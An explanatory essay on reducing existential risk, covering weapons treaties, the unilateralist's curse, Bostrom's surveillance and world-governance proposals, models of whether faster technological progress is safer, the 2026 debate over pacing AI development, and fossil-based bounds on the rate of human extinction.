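Restricting access works best when a weapon requires something rare. The difficulty of producing enriched uranium and plutonium has made it much easier to enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Cheaper or smaller equipment for making bomb material would make access harder to restrict, so Bostrom suggests discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers.

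The bargain behind the treaty is also under strain. The United Nations reported in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* that the members' five-yearly review ended in May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the third review in a row to do so. The treaty remains in force, but SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warned that nuclear states' plans to modernise and deploy more weapons would further undermine its legitimacy.

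Knowledge is harder to contain than uranium. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy was keeping nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. No private group is known to have built a hydrogen bomb since. The materials were still out of reach, which suggests that controls on materials can still work after the knowledge becomes public.

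Biological weapons are harder to control, since germs multiply and medical laboratories use much of the same equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

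Most members may well have kept their promises, and the convention strengthened the taboo against these weapons. But it did not stop a powerful government from violating it for almost two decades. If a single release could cause a total loss, widespread compliance would not be enough.

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves more successfully. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The pause was short and the scientists expected to continue afterwards, so they gave up much less than they would have under a permanent ban.

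### The unilateralist's curse

Any laboratory could have ended that pause by deciding that the research was safe. The most optimistic member of a well-meaning group then decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how this problem gets worse as the group gets larger.

In one model, a project has a true value V for the world, and each person estimates V with a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose V is −1, so the project is harmful. A person will wrongly judge it beneficial if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If people judge independently and any of them can go ahead, the chance that somebody does is 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty, even though nobody in the model is reckless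 or biased. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether the project goes ahead, becomes more misleading.

A majority vote largely solves the problem. If five people vote and respect the result, the chance that the harmful project goes ahead falls from 58% to 3%. People who cannot communicate can protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, four people do best if each acts only when their estimate of the project's value is above about +1, instead of above zero. This reduces the chance of the harmful project from 50% to 9%. It also makes them miss a few good projects, but one with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

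Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone should be less willing to do so and should defer where possible to a vote, a law or an established custom. This works for scientists who disagree in good faith but offers no protection against someone who wants to cause harm. National laws can also recreate the problem between countries, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone.

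The curse can also work in reverse, when any one member can block something useful. Review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) need consensus to reach agreement. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the 2026 conference failed because the United States insisted on criticising Iran and Iran refused to accept it. Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and the United States blocked agreement in 2015. These governments were probably protecting their own interests, so they don't fit the model exactly, but giving every member a veto makes failure likely whatever their motives.

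History seems to count against the principle, because much progress has come from people who acted against the views of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that applying their principle throughout history might not have made the world better, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession in its defense of unilateral action. But they say people may remember the successes more than the failures, such as when an Australian landowner imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 and started a plague of them. They also suggest that people in earlier times were often too deferential, so the curse may have corrected for this.

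The objection is convincing for most of science and politics, where people can usually undo a bad decision or at least learn from it. It is much weaker when the possible loss is total. If a unilateral act had destroyed humanity, no one would be left to study it, so the historical record leaves out the cases that would count most against acting alone.

### The case for surveillance and world governance

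A vote or a treaty cannot stop someone who wants to destroy civilisation and already has the means. Bostrom considers a case in which the materials for mass destruction are available everywhere and threats of punishment cannot deter everyone. The authorities would then need what he calls preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to notice anyone preparing an attack and intervene in time.

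Bostrom describes an extreme form of surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and both software and people monitor the officials. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP. He adds that the system might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

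Governments would also have to cooperate. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy. Policing within countries would also do nothing to stop governments from attacking one another. It might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations. Bostrom therefore argues that some vulnerabilities would require strong global governance as well. An international authority could order every state to give up the dangerous weapon, and either send inspectors to check or keep some weapons itself in case a state cheated. A dominant superpower could do the same job, so far as this argument goes.

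Waiting until the danger is obvious might leave too little time to respond. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament, although both understood the danger and disarming would have saved them a great deal of money. An easily copied biological weapon might leave only days to respond. Bostrom suggests building a surveillance system in advance and using little of its power until an emergency.

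Bostrom leaves open whether these measures would do more good than harm. He says the case for them is roughly as strong as the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and that people must weigh it against other considerations, which he largely sets aside.

### Permanent tyranny

The most serious objection is that a government with such powers could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe.

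Past tyrannies have not lasted. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China allowed its people more normal lives after Mao. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, draws on Caplan's work to explain that such regimes have ended through military defeat or because new leaders changed course. Rival countries also make these regimes less likely to last, since they can defeat a regime, shelter people who flee it and show its subjects that life could be better.

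A world government would have no rival governments to check it. Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* that people could not leave a badly governed world the way they can leave a badly governed country. Surveillance would also make it much harder for opponents to organise.

On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He acknowledged that this estimate involves a lot of guesswork. He also warned that people who want a world government to reduce other catastrophic risks could cause this one.

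*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, presents the risk as smaller, because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps to become permanent. It would first have to gain control of a large part of the world and then find a way to make its power last. This is reassuring in today's world of many independent states, but less so for a plan to create a single authority with the power to watch everyone, because carrying out the plan would complete some of those steps.

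The choice depends heavily on how likely the dangerous technology is. In the model above, containment that cuts the hazard tenfold lowers the century's risk by 21 percentage points, from 24% to 3%. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the real world resembles the model should expect a reduction of about 2 points. A 2% chance that the new government would become a permanent tyranny, if that were as bad as extinction, would cancel that benefit. Someone who was sure the danger was real could accept a much greater risk of tyranny.

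### Abuse and error

A surveillance system can do great harm well before it leads to permanent tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges that officials could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, and that people might become afraid to say or do anything unusual. Even a system that is built but left switched off would carry some of this danger, because a later government could switch it on. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a frightened government from building a worse one during a crisis. But a government could also remove the careful system's safeguards in a crisis.

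Even honest officials would make many mistakes. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, is planning an attack, and that each year the system detects 99% of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about eight million innocent people, a thousand for every plotter, and still miss 80 plotters. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. To reach even that ratio, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in ten thousand.

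The 80 missed plotters might be tolerable if each could only destroy a building, but if each could release a germ that killed billions, the system would fail at the task that justified it. Raising the detection rate to 99.99% would still leave a 55% chance of missing at least one of the 8,000. Some plotters might also work for the system and know how to avoid it.

### Narrower measures

Governments can reduce the danger in many cases without watching everyone. Bostrom recommends starting with the fields where a dangerous discovery seems most likely, especially biotechnology. Governments could track key materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories and make it easier for staff to report concerns. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that check their customers, instead of allowing anyone to buy a machine that makes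 DNA. These measures place most of the burden on a few specialists and businesses, and give the authorities much less power over everyone else than watching everyone would.

Narrow measures such as screening depend on the technology remaining difficult to use. When a dangerous method first appears, perhaps only a few hundred experts can use it, and careful screening might keep it from the one who would misuse it. As the method becomes easier, far more people can use it, and screening misses more of those who would misuse it. Bostrom warns that narrow measures cover only some of the possible dangers and may work only for a time. He thinks stronger policing and global governance may be the only general solution.

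Even temporary protection can greatly reduce the risk of loss if a defence is on its way. In the model with defences, 11% of histories end in loss within a century. Narrow measures that halved the hazard would reduce this to about 6%. Doubling the rate at which defences arrive would reduce it to about 7%, and doing both would bring it below 4%.

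## Is it safer to develop technology faster, slower or in a different order?

Faster research would bring both defences and new dangers sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress is usually safer in the long run, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

### Passing through danger quickly

Their argument starts from the chance that civilisation survives indefinitely. If δ is the hazard rate at each moment, then

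chance of long-run survival = e^(−∫δ dt)

This is the earlier formula e^(−H), where H is now the integral of the hazard over all future time. Long-run survival is possible only if H is finite. If the hazard is constant, however small, H is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain.

A falling hazard may be enough for long-term survival if it falls fast enough. A hazard that starts at 0.1% a year and shrinks by 1% of its value each year adds up to 0.1 over all future years, which leaves a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the hazard instead drops to half its starting level after 100 years, a third after 200 and a quarter after 300, the total grows without limit. The chance of catastrophe then reaches 60% within a million years and keeps rising towards 100%.

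Now suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. The total can then be added up over levels of technology instead of years:

total hazard = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress. The formula multiplies the hazard at each level by the time civilisation spends there, so doubling the speed halves the total hazard. If a dangerous stretch of development carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and takes 100 years to cross, the chance of surviving it is 82%. Crossing it in 50 years raises that chance to 90%.

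Faster development might increase the risk for people living through it, even if it lowers the total risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.3% a year for another 50, and then zero. At double speed, each stage lasts 25 years. The risk over the first 50 years rises from 5% to almost 10%, because civilisation reaches the more dangerous stage sooner, but the total risk falls from 18% to almost 10%.

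Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because civilisation stays at its present hazard forever. Going backwards would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the Cold War again.

All this holds only if there is a safe level of technology to reach. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and developing technology faster may only make it happen sooner.

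### Why wealth might make the world safer

So far, nothing in the argument explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that people buy more safety as they get richer. They represent the choice with a number x between 0 and 1, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things such as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky technology. Consumption and the hazard rate are then:

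consumption = A × x

hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of hazard. The exponent α describes how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β describes how strongly sacrifices lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive and that β is greater than both α and 1.

In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. But if people spend the whole gain on safety, x halves and the hazard falls to half its old level, while consumption stays the same. Whenever β > α, progress gives people enough extra wealth to reduce the danger without becoming poorer. If β > 1, the first sacrifices do the most good.

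Whether people make these sacrifices depends on how much they value extra consumption. The model's planner weighs everyone's welfare over time but gives less weight to the distant future. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about a third as much to people who consume twice as much.

When people are poor, they need extra consumption badly and have less of a future to protect, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, losing some consumption is less bad than the danger, so the planner gives some up and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after Simon Kuznets, the economist who proposed that inequality first rises and later falls as a country develops. Other economists have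 described a similar curve for pollution.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which begins in 1949, the hazard reaches 0.1% a year by 2024 and peaks around 2049. The chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%. Only about 3 percentage points of the 35% chance of catastrophe come before the peak, because the hazard falls slowly afterwards. It eventually falls by about 0.4% of its value each year, which means it takes more than 170 years to halve. The time of perils, the period of unusually high risk, would therefore last for centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast.

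The sacrifices also become very large. In the long run, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but people accept 0.8% and put the rest into safety. After a century, the share they consume has fallen by 70%. They still get richer, and the planner never has to value the distant future as highly as the present, but no society has yet sacrificed anywhere near this much to prevent extinction.

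Survival also requires γ to be greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the total hazard over time to be finite. If γ is below 1, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that the hazard settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic studies that favour a value above 1, though those studies concern ordinary choices about consumption and work rather than human extinction.

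In this model, acceleration helps because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and because the prospect of a richer future gives people more reason to protect it now. But the gain can be modest. A sudden ten-year leap in technology in 2024 would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%, the same gain as removing a one-off risk of 1.1%.

### Can money buy this kind of safety?

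Thorstad disputes this argument's account of what causes the danger. In the original version of the paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, consumption caused the risk. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, the most worrying dangers plausibly come from advancing technology instead. A laboratory could create a dangerous pathogen however much the public consumed, so a society willing to consume less would not necessarily be safer.

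Trammell and Aschenbrenner state in a footnote that their current model is robust to this criticism. They have changed the part Thorstad criticized, so that technology now raises the hazard directly. Their reply works if x represents a ban on dangerous laboratory work or a worldwide system for detecting outbreaks, since either could reduce the danger while also lowering consumption.

But the model assumes that β is greater than α, and so that enough safety can be bought. It therefore cannot show that the time of perils will end. If β were no greater than α, keeping the hazard down would require ever deeper cuts in consumption, and catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. A permanent vulnerability could put the world in that position. If there is no defence against a pathogen and anyone with the right equipment can make it, doubling everyone's income might not buy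 any more protection, and might let more people afford the equipment.

Real governments may also choose badly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner weighs every sacrifice against its benefit to the whole world, but a single government bears the full burden of its own restraint and shares the benefits with everyone else. One critic in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that rival states might fund dangerous weapons for fear of conquest, no matter how rich they were. Greater wealth would then pay for more weapons as well as more safety.

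Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present policy is far from the best available, even for a government that cares little about the distant future. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of the earlier version, finds some common objections weak but others strong, and concludes that the paper should not change anyone's views very much. The newer model deals with some of these problems, but it still depends on governments responding sensibly to danger as people get richer.

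### When safety does not keep up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. In it, the hazard is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time as (1 + t)^(−2), regardless of how fast technology grows. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and civilisation has a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and civilisation has no chance of surviving for ever.

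Some kinds of safety may depend on how much time passes. Governments need years to negotiate treaties and train inspectors, and a community may need a generation to develop a taboo. Faster computers will speed up vaccine design much more than a parliamentary vote. The case for acceleration therefore holds only if everything that affects the danger speeds up together. A company that doubles the pace of its research while its regulator works no faster has not produced the acceleration in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model.

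### When experiments are the danger

Developing technology faster is also no safer if the danger comes from developing it rather than from having it. The economist Charles Jones has modelled growth as a game of Russian roulette, in which each new technology carries its own chance of disaster. As with any transition risk, the total risk then depends on the number of experiments rather than their speed, so stopping halfway through a series of equally risky ones would roughly halve it.

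But hurrying could make each experiment more dangerous, because researchers might skip tests or start the next experiment before they understood the results of the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this with an exponent ζ on the speed of progress. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total hazard stays the same. Hurrying raises the total if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

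Good policy can make faster development safer again, depending on how the safety measures work. Monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against ten laboratories as well as against one, so running their experiments in one year instead of ten saves nine years of monitoring. Protective equipment doesn't offer this saving, because every laboratory needs its own. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, all safety measures work like sewage monitoring, and they admit that this may make faster development look better than it is.

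In the December 2024 draft of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly enough or hurrying is itself dangerous. In the December 2025 version, they find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk up to that rate, after which people have to choose between the two. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, the safest rate can be finite if ζ is above 1, but is never zero while existing technology still poses any risk.

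An example with invented numbers shows how one speed can be safest. Suppose existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year until civilisation reaches safety. New experiments add 0.025% a year at today's pace, and this added hazard grows with the square of the pace. The table gives the hazard for each "step", meaning one year of progress at today's pace.

| Pace | Existing technology, per step | New experiments, per step | Total per step |
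|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.2% | 0.0125% | 0.2125% |
| Today's | 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.125% |
| Twice today's | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Four times today's | 0.025% | 0.1% | 0.125% |

In this example, twice today's pace is safest. But if new experiments added a 0.4% risk each year at today's pace, instead of 0.025%, half of today's pace would be safest. So the same theory can support speeding up or slowing down, depending on how much of the present danger comes from existing weapons and how much from new research. 2PM concludes from the paper that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger, which is a much stronger claim than any in the passages it quotes.

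The choice between speeding up and stopping also depends on how far ahead we count the risk. Suppose safety is 100 steps away. At twice today's pace, civilisation gets there in 50 years with a total risk of 9.5%. If it halts all progress, the existing hazard also produces a risk of 9.5% over the next century, so someone who cares only about those hundred years has no reason to prefer either. After that, the fast civilisation is safe, while the halted one faces another 9.5% risk every century.

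### How long is it worth waiting?

Governments more often decide about one dangerous technology than about the pace of all progress. They can allow it now and accept a transition risk, or wait for someone to make it safer while other risks continue.

Suppose introducing the technology now carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and waiting would remove this risk completely. Other risks total 0.1% a year and would end once the technology was safely in use. Going ahead now gives a 99% chance of survival. Waiting T years gives a chance of 0.999^T, which falls to 99% after about ten years, so waiting improves the odds only if the delay is shorter than that. If waiting would remove only half of the 1% risk, the delay would have to be shorter than about five years.

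As a rough rule, the longest worthwhile delay is the transition risk removed divided by the yearly risk from everything else.

| What waiting achieves | Other risks 0.01% a year | Other risks 0.1% a year | Other risks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts a 1% risk to 0.5% | 50 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| Removes a 1% risk | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| Cuts a 10% risk to 5% | 540 years | 54 years | 5 years |
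| Removes a 10% risk | 1,050 years | 105 years | 10 years |

How long it is worth waiting depends heavily on the assumption that the new technology would end the other risks. If it would only halve them, each year of delay adds half as much risk, and the longest delay worth accepting to remove a 1% risk doubles to twenty years. If it would do nothing about them, waiting adds no risk, though it postpones the technology's other benefits. For example, the risk of nuclear war is no reason to hurry the approval of a new painkiller, because the painkiller wouldn't protect anyone from it.

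The break-even point is the longest delay that does no harm, but the best delay is usually much shorter. In his 2021 paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Damon Binder compared the risk of waiting to launch advanced AI with the risk of going ahead. He found that one should stop waiting when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch is no greater than the yearly risk from everything else.

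Suppose a technology has a 10% transition risk that halves every five years, while other risks run at 0.1% a year. The best time to go ahead is after about 19 years, when the transition risk has fallen to 0.7%. The overall chance of survival is then about 97%, compared with 90% for going ahead at once. Waiting longer would make the technology safer, but the other risks would outweigh the gain. If the other risks were 1% a year, the best delay would be only about three years.

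### Whose survival counts?

These calculations measure whether humanity survives. The result changes greatly if the aim is instead to keep the people now alive from dying. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The disease stands for ageing and every other ordinary cause of death, which together kill about 170,000 people a day.

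Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligent AI could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching the AI has a probability p of killing everyone at once, it still increases expected remaining life when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years the AI would add. If it added only 20 years on average, the limit would fall to 33%.

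Bostrom finds that the best length of time to delay AI while researchers make it safer is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. The best delay is shorter when safety work progresses very quickly, because it is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In many cases, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before using it fully. This makes sense if researchers learn most about safety from systems close to the final one.

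Bostrom's delays are short mainly because ordinary death is so common. People with an average of 40 years left to live face a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% used above. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of catastrophe justifies a delay of about five months instead of ten years. But ordinary deaths do not end humanity, so someone who also wants future generations to exist will not treat a year of them as equivalent to a 2.5% chance of extinction.

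Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist. An introduction to the paper says that other important factors would have to be weighed before anyone could say which timing was best overall. Bostrom also cites his 2003 paper, which argued that very long delays could be best if future people count and the delays make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless calls the new paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

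### Protective technologies first

Changing the order of inventions can reduce risk more than changing the speed of all of them. This approach, called differential technology development, means speeding up protective technologies, slowing down dangerous ones, or both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose main results concern technology as a whole, agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than a general change of pace.

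Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and a complete defence in 40. Between those dates, the hazard is 0.5% a year.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Risk in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 40 | 9.5% |
| Everything goes twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 20 | 4.9% |
| Everything goes half as fast | Year 40 | Year 80 | 18% |
| Only the danger comes sooner | Year 10 | Year 40 | 14% |
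| Only the danger comes later | Year 30 | Year 40 | 4.9% |
| The defence comes first | Year 20 | Year 15 | 0% |

Delaying the dangerous technology by ten years reduces the risk as much as doubling the pace of all technological development. Developing the defence first removes the risk, so the general pace of research no longer affects it.

The theory of rising wealth offers some support for this approach. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in one of Jones's models, growth competes with safety for the same inventors but is not harmful in itself. As people get richer, they gain more from moving inventors into safety work than from further growth. They may therefore choose slower growth for the same reason that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner sacrifices consumption.

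The main difficulty with developing protective technologies first is telling them apart from dangerous ones. A method for predicting which mutations will make a virus more infectious could help scientists prepare a vaccine or help an attacker design the virus. Some defences also cannot come first, because nobody can make a vaccine against an unidentified pathogen. General measures such as sewage monitoring avoid both problems, because they work against many diseases and are of little use to an attacker.

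Technologies also depend on one another, so a government that tries to advance only the defence may bring the danger closer too. Bostrom represents this in his urn with elastic bands that tie some of the balls together. A general increase in research may also bring the danger forward by more than the defence, as in the fourth row of the table. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that more people can usefully work in parallel on building an unsafe AI than on building a safe one.

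Society can pursue differential development without settling the argument over the best overall speed. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, which criticises the assumption that freezing technology would keep society as safe as it is now, lists differential development as an alternative both to accelerating through the time of perils and to shutting down dangerous research. The approach requires someone to fund defences before the threat exists, and rival laboratories and governments to hold back from the same lines of research.

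### The dispute over pacing AI

The 2026 argument over AI depends on the same quantities. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If other existential risks run at 0.1% a year, waiting two years lowers the chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points, so the delay improves the overall chance if it reduces the risk from AI by just slightly more than that. On Bostrom's measure, the loss from the same delay is about 5%.

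*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the most dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. If the background risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, a 30-year halt lowers the chance of survival by about 3 percentage points. Someone who thinks the halt would remove a 10% risk would therefore expect it to improve the odds overall.

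Both calculations assume that developers would use the time well. Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023 because the models could not yet do much that was dangerous, Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports. He now thinks current models give researchers far more evidence about what can go wrong. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks and move more than a hundred additional employees into areas such as safety and monitoring, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A few weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. If so, it now does in six months what used to take a year, and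 a six-week delay gives back only about a quarter of the time that outside researchers have lost.

A delay by one company or country may also fail to delay the technology. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Amodei himself says that pacing must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Waiting could increase the transition risk if a less careful rival developed the technology first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two states and finds that both can have selfish reasons to pause, provided the risk of catastrophe outweighs what each expects to gain from racing.

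## How can the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

Every calculation about how long to wait has used an assumed background risk, such as 0.1% a year. Because humanity has never gone extinct, nobody can check that figure against the frequency of past extinctions. Researchers reason from how long humanity has survived, smaller accidents that could have become larger ones, or the opinions of people who have studied the question.

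### What a long record of survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's age to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. They assume a constant annual extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about one chance in 500 million of lasting that long. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance is 10%, and at 1 in a million it is 82%.

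The upper bound on the catastrophe rate μ depends on how improbable we allow our survival over time t to have been. If we reject every rate that gives survival less than a 10% chance, solving e^(−μt) = 0.1 gives a highest acceptable rate of 2.3 / t. If we reject only rates that give survival less than a one-in-a-million chance, the bound rises to 13.8 / t.

| Record of survival | Length in years | Highest yearly rate, allowing 1-in-10 luck | Highest yearly rate, allowing 1-in-a-million luck |
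|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The survival record of the genus Homo gives the lowest upper bound on the extinction rate, 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 over a century. The shortest record gives 1 in 870 over a century at the same 10% standard. The 10% is the chance of surviving as long as the record shows if the true rate equals the bound. It is also the chance that the true rate exceeds the bound only if we assumed beforehand that every rate was equally likely.

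The bound based on the genus is also less secure than it looks, because several human species died out during those two million years and the genus survived only through the others. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare their results with the fossil record of other mammals, where the highest estimate is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or an annual chance of about 1 in 560,000 for any one species. This rate is well below the bounds based on modern humans but slightly above the one based on the genus. For our own species, 1 in 87,000 is the safer figure.

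This method covers even natural hazards that nobody has identified yet. The known hazards seem rare enough to be consistent with its results. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, but humans survived the most severe one of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

None of this sets an upper limit on the risk from new technology, because the bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. The same calculation for that period rules out only yearly rates above 2.8%, and a rate of 2.8% would mean a 94% risk over a century.

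Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy, who put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on the natural risk. Kennedy's estimate and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses.

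Modern life can also make natural hazards worse. Air travel spreads disease, and a government might mistake an asteroid strike for a nuclear attack. The natural bound is still useful in such cases. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least 14 times, or 870 times if the bound from the genus is right.

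### Nobody records an extinction

A long record of survival may also mislead, because only survivors can examine it. If 99 out of a hundred intelligent species died out before developing science, the scientists of the remaining species would find an unbroken record of survival and might conclude that extinction is rare. This is an observer selection effect. An event that would have prevented our existence cannot appear in our past, however probable it was. Beard, Rowe and Fox describe the resulting gap in the evidence as an "anthropic shadow" in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020).

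Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this could distort their bound by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own history, and what record the survivors would then see. In the simplest version, that ability arises by chance at a constant rate. If extinction were very likely, most of the few species that reached this stage would have done so unusually fast, and they would see a short record. If extinction took 1,000 years on average and science took a million, the typical species that developed science would be only about 1,000 years old. Our record of 200,000 years would therefore still be strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. Even in the worst case of this version, the bound rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

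The bound fails if every species needs the same fixed time to develop science. If that time is exactly 195,000 years, all observers who survive to do science will have at least that much history behind them, and only the last 5,000 years provide evidence about the risk. The effect is nearly the same if an earlier start is possible but extraordinarily unlikely.

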